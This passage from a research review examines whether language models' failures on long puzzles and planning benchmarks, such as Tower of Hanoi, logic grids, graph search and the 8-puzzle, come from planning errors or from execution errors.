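Lawsen's second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models had lost marks for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those sizes, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, and that the first wrong move there could come as early as the fourth.

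The third objection is the most relevant to planning. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but gives no exact figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Still, a model that writes a working recursive function has the plan, and a computer can then make the 32,767 moves without error. The model may well have remembered the function from its training data, so the test doesn't show that it could have devised the plan. A later section covers Python programs for all four puzzles.

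*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting 10 times. To avoid the output limit, the study asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and restarted the model from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is evidence against the output limit as an explanation, but the new prompts may also have made the task harder, because a model restarted partway through must first work out which part of the recursion its position belongs to, instead of following the recursion in order from the beginning.

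In another experiment, two copies of the model took turns and did worse. The pair struggled with four or more disks, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth endlessly. This looks like a planning failure, even though the model almost certainly knows the plan for this puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can take another across, return for the next, and repeat these two steps until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine exists, and very few sequences work.

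The difficulty of River Crossing therefore depends on how hard the plan is to find, and the number of moves is a poor guide to it. Shojaee and colleagues showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred Hanoi moves, even when given the method, which is less than their title claims. Lawsen's comment showed that some of the River Crossing results were worthless and that the models had the Hanoi plan, but it did not show that they left out moves only to save space.

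### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues argue that models solving the Tower of Hanoi must have the plan, because they follow it correctly for many moves before they fail. Their running-sum task, described earlier, tests models when there is no plan to find and they only have to look up numbers between −99 and 99 and add them.

In the simplest version, the model gets one word per turn and must answer immediately. All but the two smallest of the seven models tested made almost no mistakes on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although they had no more knowledge of the task than the smaller ones.

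Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varying how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. It fell much further as they added more wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in a likely way continues a text full of errors with more errors. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone caused almost no loss of accuracy, but wrong answers in the history still lowered it.

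Reasoning models showed little of the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. A simpler explanation is that they start afresh each turn, without their earlier reasoning or referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped the non-reasoning models, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

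Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the pᵗ formula, these lengths imply about one mistake in 2,000 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 10,000 for GPT-5.

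These figures show that a model can fail a long task through execution alone, and that the length it can manage varies widely between models that all do very well on short problems. They don't measure how much execution contributes to any other failure. Addition is also an easier test of execution than a puzzle, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each puzzle move depends on every move before it.

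### Which part of a step goes wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, returned to Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and a better plan for Checker Jumping. In the prompt, they list the patterns that lead to a dead end, such as two adjacent checkers of one colour blocking the other colour, and tell the model to make any legal move that avoids them. This rule always leads to the solution, so the model doesn't need to search. The model has to write both its move and the resulting board, which lets them distinguish wrong moves from wrong board updates.

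They also ran each step in a fresh call that contained only the rules, the strategy and the current board, so earlier mistakes could not influence the model and any step could be tested many times. The two puzzles were difficult in different ways.

On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. Majority voting removes most errors like these. Pushkin and Abbé cite Meyerson and colleagues, who in 2025 used a similar method to have language models complete a Hanoi task of about a million steps without an error.

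On Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but at a few the models were wrong more than half the time. o4-mini had such steps from 12 checkers of each colour upward, and GPT-5.2 had them at 15. Voting can't correct a step at which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The cause was a simple copying error. When a checker joined a long row of its own colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out as it copied the row, which made the new board one space too short, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The hard steps also differed between models, so the difficulty didn't come from the puzzle itself.

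Pushkin and Abbé confirmed this by testing the two halves of a step separately. With 32 votes per step, o4-mini was about as accurate when it had to choose the move and write the new board as when it was given the move and only had to write the board, so choosing the move added hardly any errors. In this puzzle, then, when the model failed with a supplied plan, it had miscopied a row of letters, which is an execution error rather than a planning error.

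Their remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for the next step several times. If the answers disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current board and the previous one, and LEAD chooses the next step by a vote among the overlapping predictions. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with plain voting to 56% with LEAD. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each colour, which take 323 moves. The approach works partly because an error can depend on where the model starts. With 15 of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

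The Hanoi errors are harder to classify. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini mostly chose wrong moves and seldom updated the pegs wrongly. By the definitions used here, the wrong moves are execution errors, because the strategy in the prompt already determines each move and the model misapplied it. They would be planning errors if planning meant choosing moves. A program that applied the strategy would prevent all of these mistakes, whereas one that only updated the pegs would prevent few of them.

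### Legal moves that lead nowhere

The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A tile next to the gap can slide into it, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, but there is no simple rule for choosing the moves. A tile often has to leave its correct place to let another one pass.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 sliding-tile puzzles to four models without access to code. In the ordinary version, the model wrote out the whole sequence of moves. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when its prompt contained worked examples of a search that scored each move by how far the tiles were from their places. The other models solved few or none, mostly because they tried to slide tiles that weren't next to the gap.

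Feedback helped GPT-5-Thinking, which then solved 68%. After a failure, the model was told what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was, and it could continue from the last valid board up to three times. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough, and each took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

To isolate planning, Schepanowski and Ling had a program keep the board and list the legal moves. The model picked one, the program made the move, and the next prompt showed the new board. A run ended when a position repeated or after 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually lasted all 50 moves, but the roughly 47 legal moves it made per puzzle reduced the tiles' total distance from their places by only about six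 squares on average.

The models failed to solve the puzzles even though the program prevented every illegal move. This would be the clearest planning failure in the literature, except that the setup must also have made the puzzles harder, since GPT-5-Thinking had solved up to 30% of them without the program. Each prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model could not see which positions it had already visited or any plan it had just made. The prompt also asked for the move that made "the most progress toward the goal", which encourages the short-sighted choices that fail in this puzzle.

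An ordinary solver that relies on rough estimates needs a memory to avoid going in circles, though a perfect planner wouldn't, because it could work out the best route from any board. The zero therefore overstates the models' weakness, but the weakness is real, because the prompt showed the models their previous move and told them not to undo it, and according to Schepanowski and Ling, they often undid it anyway.

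The running-sum result also suggests that long execution isn't the main problem here. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,000 supplied steps, yet it failed most puzzles that need no more than 31 moves. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a model may examine hundreds of boards in its reasoning before it finds those moves, and could misread any of them. But it has to examine that many only because it wasn't given the plan.

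*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents, language models that act in an environment over many steps. In environments without randomness, agents that chose one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered from them. Keeping several candidate paths didn't help if the agent still scored them step by step. Agents that judged a step by where it could lead stayed on a correct path much longer and could recover from errors at any point. We would expect this if the failures came from the choice of steps.

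### Agents that leave their own plans

In real work nobody supplies the plan, and an agent often writes its own before starting. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow the plans they write. The study used three recent open models and four benchmarks: household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and two sets of web tasks. The agent first chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote it out. With the plan in its prompt, it then worked in the usual loop of reasoning briefly, acting and reading the result.

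A program compared each agent's actions with its plan and counted the plan as followed if the agent carried out, in order, all the steps the program could match. On three of the benchmarks, agents followed between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, they followed between 42% and 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, the model Gemma-4-26B followed half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven.

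These percentages are rough because agreement between the program and human readers was only modest, and agreement among the readers was just as low. Departing from a plan also isn't always a mistake. For example, an agent that planned to get a mug from the cupboard should look elsewhere if the cupboard is empty.

Oota and colleagues therefore also measured what happens when a program enforces the plan by handing the model its parts in turn. These are the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the household tasks:

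| How the agent works | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% |
| Own plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% |
| Plan enforced one step at a time and revised after each | 63.3% |
| Subgoals handed out one by one | 84.0% |
| Several plans carried out, best result kept | 91.8% |

The table shows that several things contribute to the rise from 48% to 92%, which the abstract attributes to better execution. Holding the agent to a fixed plan adds less than eight points. Revising the plan and dividing the task into subgoals add more, and both involve planning. The score in the last row also benefits from extra attempts, but they alone don't explain it, because the best of three runs without a plan, chosen in the same way, still scored 12 to 38 points lower, depending on the model.

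The agents were poor at choosing what kind of plan to make, doing no better than a policy that picked each kind as often as they did but ignored the task. Oota and colleagues also had a language model grade the plans, but the grades barely predicted which tasks would succeed. In the household tasks, DeepSeek's unenforced plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, as high as any others, yet led to the fewest successes of any kind of plan. The grades don't show whether the agents failed to carry out good plans or the plans looked good but didn't suit the task.

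### Which planning failures were execution failures

The collapse on Tower of Hanoi was mostly an execution failure. The models could state the plan, having it in the prompt made no difference, and similar models got much further once they handled each step separately and errors in one answer could be corrected using others. The failures on the long Checker Jumping puzzles in LEAD were also execution failures, since the prompt included the strategy and the errors were miscopied rows. Planning errors remain a likely cause of the early collapse at four checkers of each colour in *The Illusion of Thinking*, because those models had either no strategy or instructions to search, and they failed on boards much too short to cause the copying problem.

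In River Crossing, the failures at six or more pairs weren't errors. Those at three pairs could be planning errors, but some may have come from misapplying the rule about agents. In one printed trace with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sends both actors across, which is allowed, and then reports a problem that Shojaee and colleagues mark as a false alarm. A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat, where the correct sequence is hardest to find. Nobody tested that version with a plan supplied, which would show how much of the remaining difficulty is planning.

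The evidence from Blocks World is inconclusive. The prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, which is a much harder problem than finding any solution, but the simulator accepted solutions of any length. A model that failed may have been searching for the shortest solution when a longer one would have passed.

Only the 8-puzzle failures still count as planning failures, even if the experiment's design exaggerates them. The 8-puzzle is also the task most like the seating puzzle. In both, the rules are simple, each step is easy to check, and the wording doesn't indicate which step to take first.

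## Tests that raise the amount of search

If language models are weak at planning, they should fail more often as puzzles require more search. Several groups have tested this by generating puzzles that require a measurable amount of search and recording how accuracy changes as that amount increases. The models work without tools, so they can't use a program to do the search.

The results are hard to interpret because puzzles that need more search usually need more steps too. A model that always chose the right step but sometimes carried it out wrongly would also do worse on these puzzles. The tests are most informative about planning when they vary the amount of search independently of the number of steps.

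### Logic grids

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles, also known as zebra puzzles. Each has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has N values, one per house, and the clues allow only one way to fill the grid. In one example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses. They drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The clues amount to this:

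- Arnold doesn't live in house 1.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer doesn't live in house 1.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker doesn't live in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left and so can't live in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. Eric therefore lives in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Arnold can't live in house 1, so he lives in house 2, which means Peter lives in house 1 and drinks tea. Eric must then be the photographer and Peter the gardener. Unlike this puzzle, many of the larger ones require assumptions.

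To make a puzzle, a program fills a grid at random and lists clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one by one, as long as a solver confirms that the rest still allow only one solution. About 10 clues remain on average. There are 25 grid sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes, and 40 puzzles of each size.

Lin and colleagues measure difficulty in two ways. One is the number of candidate grids before the solver reads any clues. The values of one attribute can be arranged across N houses in N! ways, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1, so M attributes allow (N!)ᴹ grids. Three houses with four attributes give 6⁴, or 1,296 candidates. Four houses with three attributes give 24³, or 13,824, although both grids have 12 cells. The earlier seating puzzle, with four seats and only names to place, has 24 candidates. The largest puzzles in the set have about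 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

The other measure is the number of conflicts Z3 encounters, which are contradictions that force it to backtrack. If Z3 solves a puzzle with no conflicts, forward deduction is usually enough. The count depends partly on luck. In the earlier five-clause example, a solver meets one conflict if it starts with "x is false" and none if it starts with "x is true". Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and took the average.

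### Why conflicts are the better measure of search

The number of candidate grids is a poor measure of search because it ignores the clues. If the clues of a six-by-six puzzle stated the contents of every cell, the puzzle would still have 1.4 × 10¹⁷ candidates, but a model could solve it by copying. The length of the answer, however, always grows with the grid, from four cells to 36.

The number of conflicts depends on the clues. Two puzzles with the same grid size need equally long answers, but one may be solvable by forward deduction alone while Z3 reaches twenty dead ends on the other. Comparing accuracy on such pairs would nearly isolate the effect of search. Lin and colleagues treat size and conflicts as complementary measures and don't make this comparison. They plot accuracy against conflicts for all sizes together, and larger grids more often require backtracking, so the plot doesn't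 separate the effect of search from that of size.

Even that comparison wouldn't completely separate planning errors from execution errors. Exploring a dead end takes deductions, and a model can get any of them wrong. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, OpenAI's o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. More search therefore means more steps to carry out, even when the final answer stays the same length. The number of conflicts also depends on how Z3 works. A person might avoid some of Z3's dead ends by starting in a better place, as we did with Cleo.

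### Scores on the logic grids

Each model saw one solved example and had to fill every cell correctly. These are some of the results, in percent, by the number of candidate grids:

| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
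| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(For o1, Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs.)

Most models failed once a puzzle had more than about 10⁷ candidates or 20 conflicts, a pattern Lin and colleagues call the "curse of complexity". Larger models did better only on small puzzles. The 405-billion-parameter Llama has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest model in the table, but neither solved any of the largest puzzles. Training for long reasoning, as with o1 and DeepSeek-R1, helped much more than increasing model size.

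Execution errors alone could produce a curve of this shape. Suppose a model always chooses the right step but fills each cell correctly with probability 0.97. By the pᵗ formula, it would solve 89% of the two-by-two grids and 33% of the six-by-six grids. o1's scores fall by a similar amount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fall much faster, which could also be explained by a higher error rate or one that rises during a long solution.

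Lin and colleagues read summaries of o1's hidden reasoning on ChatGPT's website and sometimes saw the model find a contradiction and return to an earlier assumption. They hardly ever saw this in GPT-4o's reasoning. The solutions that o1 showed the user were less orderly. One ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for a man named Bob, then put him in house 3 without mentioning house 2. The answer was right, so o1 had either ruled out house 2 in its hidden reasoning or guessed.

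Newer models have solved nearly all of these puzzles. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page ranks Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B A22B Thinking first of eight models, with 97.3%. If that is the share of all 1,000 puzzles, the model failed 27. Even if all 27 were among the 200 largest, it solved 86.5% of those, about twice o1's share. The benchmark's official ranking is out of date. In June 2026 its leader was still o3-mini, a model from January 2025, with 91.7% (Skaisgiris, Pammer et al., 2026, *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*).

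Skaisgiris and colleagues therefore added 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses, ten attributes and 10⁴⁶ candidates. They tested open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, and none solved more than 1.25% of the puzzles without help. But the limit of 30,720 tokens per answer may explain much of this poor performance. One model, gpt-oss-20b, ran out of tokens before answering on every puzzle, though it solved 84.75% when it only had to describe the puzzles to a solver.

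Skaisgiris and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens on the original puzzles. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B solved 70.9%, while the reasoning version solved 35.5%. They suggest that long reasoning leads the model to dwell on irrelevant details. A simpler explanation is that the limit cut the reasoning version off, since o1-preview had used over 5,000 tokens per puzzle on average. An accuracy curve can therefore fall because of a token limit, even if the model makes no reasoning errors.

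### Graphs with more branches

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied search and length separately in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. Models had to find a path through a network of numbered nodes, using a prompt that listed the one-way connections in no useful order. For example, a model might be given 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3 and have to find a path from 5 to 6. Node 5 leads to both 4 and 3, but 4 leads only to 1, a dead end, so the path is 5, 3, 6.

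This graph has two branches at the start, and a searcher who follows both one step at a time needs two rounds to know which is right. Rameshkumar and colleagues call this number of rounds the lookahead. It is a better guide to how much search is needed than the size of the graph. On the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark, o3-mini found 99% of the paths and DeepSeek-R1 found 96%. Those graphs have at least 26 nodes, but so many connections that the average lookahead is below 2.

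The new graphs had 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches and lookaheads from 2 to 800. As the lookahead grew, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly. For the reasoning models, the drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier on graphs with more branches. OpenAI's larger model o3, which the researchers could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths on graphs with two branches and none on graphs with more. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits and tended to write less as the lookahead grew, so the limits didn't cause the drop.

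The same graphs can serve as proofs. Each connection becomes a rule with invented words, such as "if someone is imuack, they are detmi", and the model only has to give the next step of the proof. Accuracy dropped much earlier on this task, at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It then settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, as if the models were guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same pattern on their path-star graphs, but their models could not write anything before choosing.

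Planning failures may not fully explain these results, because models also failed on very long chains of nodes, where each node has only one way forward and there is nothing to choose. They did better on chains than on graphs with two branches. When the prompt listed the connections in the order of the path, all the models were almost perfect, so their trouble with chains was in finding the next connection in a long, shuffled list.

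DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that this also explains many failures on branching graphs. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 cases with a lookahead of at least 300 in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a connection partway along, and in the other five it had missed one of the branches at the start. After the mistake, it followed the wrong branch correctly to the end. In 20 other cases, R1 gave a wrong path, and 16 of those paths contained an invented connection.

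Overlooking a listed connection is a parsing error by the definitions used here, or an execution error if each lookup counts as a step. R1's plan to follow every branch would have worked. Graphs with more branches also have longer lists of connections, so the earlier drop on those graphs isn't clear evidence of weak planning either. The proof task is harder to judge because o3's reasoning is hidden and R1's failures came from the graph task.

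### Planning tasks that models now solve

The longest-running argument about whether language models can plan concerns automated planning, where the answer is a list of actions. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued from 2022 onwards that the models can't do it. Their benchmark, PlanBench, became a common test. The version that *ARBOR* (2026) draws on has 2,270 questions, and the model sees one example before writing each plan. Some tasks ask it to restack blocks. Others are the same puzzles with different words for the blocks and actions, to test whether the model reasons about the rules or recognises familiar wording. Huang and colleagues recount that models from GPT-3 to o1 repeatedly failed to plan reliably in evaluations.

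Corrêa and colleagues tested later models on much harder tasks. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. The new block puzzles have up to 477 blocks and can take over 1,000 moves. A program generated 45 tasks in each of eight domains, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training, and another program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more than the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had 30 minutes per task.

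They then replaced every name in the tasks with random letters, which doesn't affect a conventional planner or change the amount of search required. GPT-5 solved 152 tasks, down from 205, and GPT-4.1 solved none, down from 20. Much of their success had therefore depended on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, down from 245. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, so memory of similar puzzles can't be the main explanation for its performance.

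The results by domain show how much of this success involves search:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | collect spanners along a one-way route and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | carry passengers by elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
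| Transport | deliver packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Floortile | paint floor tiles with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Rovers | gather samples and images with rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| All | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's biggest leads are in Spanner and Childsnack, where the same short pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, picking up every spanner on the way always works, and the rest is routine. Blocksworld also has a routine: Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which can take hundreds of moves but almost no search. Sokoban has no such routine, and a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Gemini solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks, and the conventional planner solved about half.

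So the total measures more than search, but it shows that the best models can find a workable plan and carry it out over hundreds of steps. The earlier findings still hold for the models of their time. GPT-3.5 fails completely here too, and GPT-4.1 solves nothing once the names are scrambled.

The conventional planners also keep two practical advantages. They run on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically need only seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone takes over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Language models also don't guarantee that their plans are valid or that they will find a plan when one exists, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan with a separate program and throw out the invalid ones. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models could help with planning if paired with exact checkers, and the new results don't remove the need for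 a checker. The results also don't cover finding the shortest plan, where Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners are still far ahead.

### Two abilities behind one score

Huang and colleagues, whose two planning abilities an earlier section introduced, offer a reason why a rising total may hide a weakness. Their statistical model gives the chance of a correct answer as a product:

> P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

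Here θ₁ is the model's ability to judge single actions and their effects, and θ₂ is its ability to judge which states are reachable. The question's difficulty on each is b₁ and b₂, and the function σ turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability of success. A model with a 95% chance of success on the first factor and a 10% chance on the second answers correctly 9.5% of the time. On tasks where the second factor is easy, better judgement of single actions can by itself raise accuracy from near zero to near 100%.

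Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions about which facts could ever become true, to find out what keeps θ₂ low even in the larger models. Adding a complete list of reachable states to the prompt raised accuracy from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to produce the list itself by writing a program, accuracy was only 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the puzzle wrongly or listed the wrong states. The researchers conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one.

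The study's other questions support this less well. The complete list of states made no real difference to accuracy on questions about what every successful plan must pass through (53.8% without it and 52.3% with it). On questions about which actions could never become possible, the list raised accuracy only from 6.9% to 10.0%. A missing list of states therefore explains only part of the weakness. The study didn't include the strongest models, so we don't know whether θ₂ is still low in a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's Sokoban score is what we would expect if θ₂ were low, but long solutions could also lower that score.

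### Railway puzzles for current models

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Planning*, tested models from autumn 2026 on puzzles that combine search with movement. A model sees a picture of a railway board and lays the missing track with a limited number of pieces. It must submit the whole layout before a simulator moves all the cars at once. The cars must reach the engine in the right order without derailing or colliding, and some must stop at stations or wait at gates on the way. If the layout fails, the model sees images of what went wrong and can try again, up to five attempts in all.

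To measure search, Li and colleagues wrote a solver that counts how many track placements it tries before it finds a solution. Their 200 hard puzzles all take more than 100,000. Another 1,000 puzzles range from easy to hard. The table gives the percentage of each set that four of the nine models solved:

| Model | Hard, first attempt | Hard, within five | Mixed, first attempt | Mixed, within five |
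|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.5 | 39.5 | 59.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.5 | 5.5 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 50.9 |

The other five models solved at most 10% of the hard set. Li and colleagues didn't test any Gemini models or Anthropic's larger models, so the best scores may understate what current models can do.

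They also came closer than the other studies in this section to testing parsing, execution and planning separately. GPT-6.1 Terra did three tasks on 180 of the mixed puzzles. When asked only to copy the board, it got every detail right 97.2% of the time, so it rarely misread the picture. The execution task gave it a working layout as text, and it correctly predicted the state of the board at four later moments in 91.3% of cases. When it had to plan the layout itself, its first attempt worked only 22.8% of the time, or 24.3% when it received the board as exact text.

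Execution errors may account for part of the gap between 91.3% and about 24%, even though it looks like a planning gap. The prediction questions covered at most ten steps, while half of the mixed puzzles take 17 or more. Building a layout also requires predicting how several candidates would run. In a smaller test with 22 puzzles, Li and colleagues changed one distant piece of track so that it altered a car's route, and Terra's predictions were right 78.8% of the time. At that accuracy, if its mistakes were independent, Terra would predict five such layouts all correctly about 30% of the time.

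Li and colleagues also used a regression, which estimates the effect of each property of a puzzle while holding the others fixed. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, the solver's search count and the amount of track that cars had to travel in opposite directions both had a clear effect on success within five attempts. The number of steps in the run had no clear effect once the other properties were included. This result is better evidence than a simple curve for the claim that something other than length makes the puzzles hard. But length still matters in another form, because both models also did worse on puzzles that needed more pieces of track.

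Language models can do worse when the cars' routes overlap more, even if the solver's effort is similar. Among puzzles of medium search effort, Terra solved 76% within five attempts when the cars shared at most two squares of track, but only 4% when they shared more than twelve. Sol's rate fell from 100% to 80%. The number of dead ends a solver reaches is therefore an imperfect guide to how hard a puzzle is for a language model to plan.

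Terra had the same difficulty on its second attempts. Of 417 revisions made after a failed first layout, 175 removed the fault shown in the images, but only 43 of these solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed elsewhere, often because the new track that saved one car got in the way of another.

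## Adding search through prompting and training

If a language model's main weakness is choosing steps, letting it try several steps and drop the bad ones should help more than giving it a calculator. Researchers have added this kind of search through prompts and through training. Both methods usually give the model more computation and more chances to catch a mistake, so a higher score alone isn't evidence that it plans better. The most useful comparisons hold the amount of generated text roughly constant.

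### A tree of partial solutions

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports that any four numbers can form nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to tell from the numbers where to start.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built a search for this game out of two prompts to GPT-4. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, it works like this:

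1. Propose: one prompt asks for possible next steps, each combining two numbers. GPT-4 might offer 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. Rate: the other prompt asks whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and GPT-4 answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rates each candidate three times.
3. Keep the best: a program keeps the five candidates with the highest ratings.
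4. Expand: the program repeats the process for each of them. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and in the third round 4 × 6 = 24.

The step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. A chain of thought that starts this way has already failed, and Python would calculate the same 13. The tree search can discard the step because it has other steps to continue from.

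Yao and colleagues tested 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Tree search, one candidate kept | 45% |
| Tree search, five candidates kept | 74% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first of their three steps. Yao and colleagues count a step as failed if it is invalid or leaves numbers that can't make 24, and they point out that a chain can fail this way within its first three symbols, such as "4 + 9". These early failures suggest planning errors. But only one in ten of the remaining chains reached 24, and the later failures could include arithmetic errors.

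The search still solved 45% of the problems when it kept only one candidate per step and so couldn't return to a rejected option. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on keeping alternatives, and comparing several options before choosing one evidently helped a lot.

The last row of the table allows a comparison with similar amounts of generated text. It favors chain of thought, because it counts a game as solved if any of the 100 chains is right. Those chains took about 6,700 generated tokens per game and the tree search about 5,500, yet the tree search solved 25 percentage points more of the games. The tree search cost more, $0.74 per game against $0.47, but spending the difference on about 60 more chains would probably not have closed the gap. If every chain had a 4% chance on every game, 100 chains would solve 98% of the games. They solved half, so on the other half GPT-4 almost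 never found a right route without the search.

Yao and colleagues tested whether proposing or rating steps matters more by splitting the two jobs between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5 doing both, the search solved 19%. Using GPT-4 only to rate raised this to 31%, and using it only to propose raised it to 64%. They conclude that proposing is the bottleneck. But the proposer has to think of promising steps, calculate the results and list the remaining numbers correctly, so this comparison doesn't separate planning from execution.

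A simpler tree search raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86% to 90% on 100 GSM8K problems, where the plan usually follows from the story. We would expect a small gain here if search mainly helps with planning, but GPT-4 also had less room to improve.

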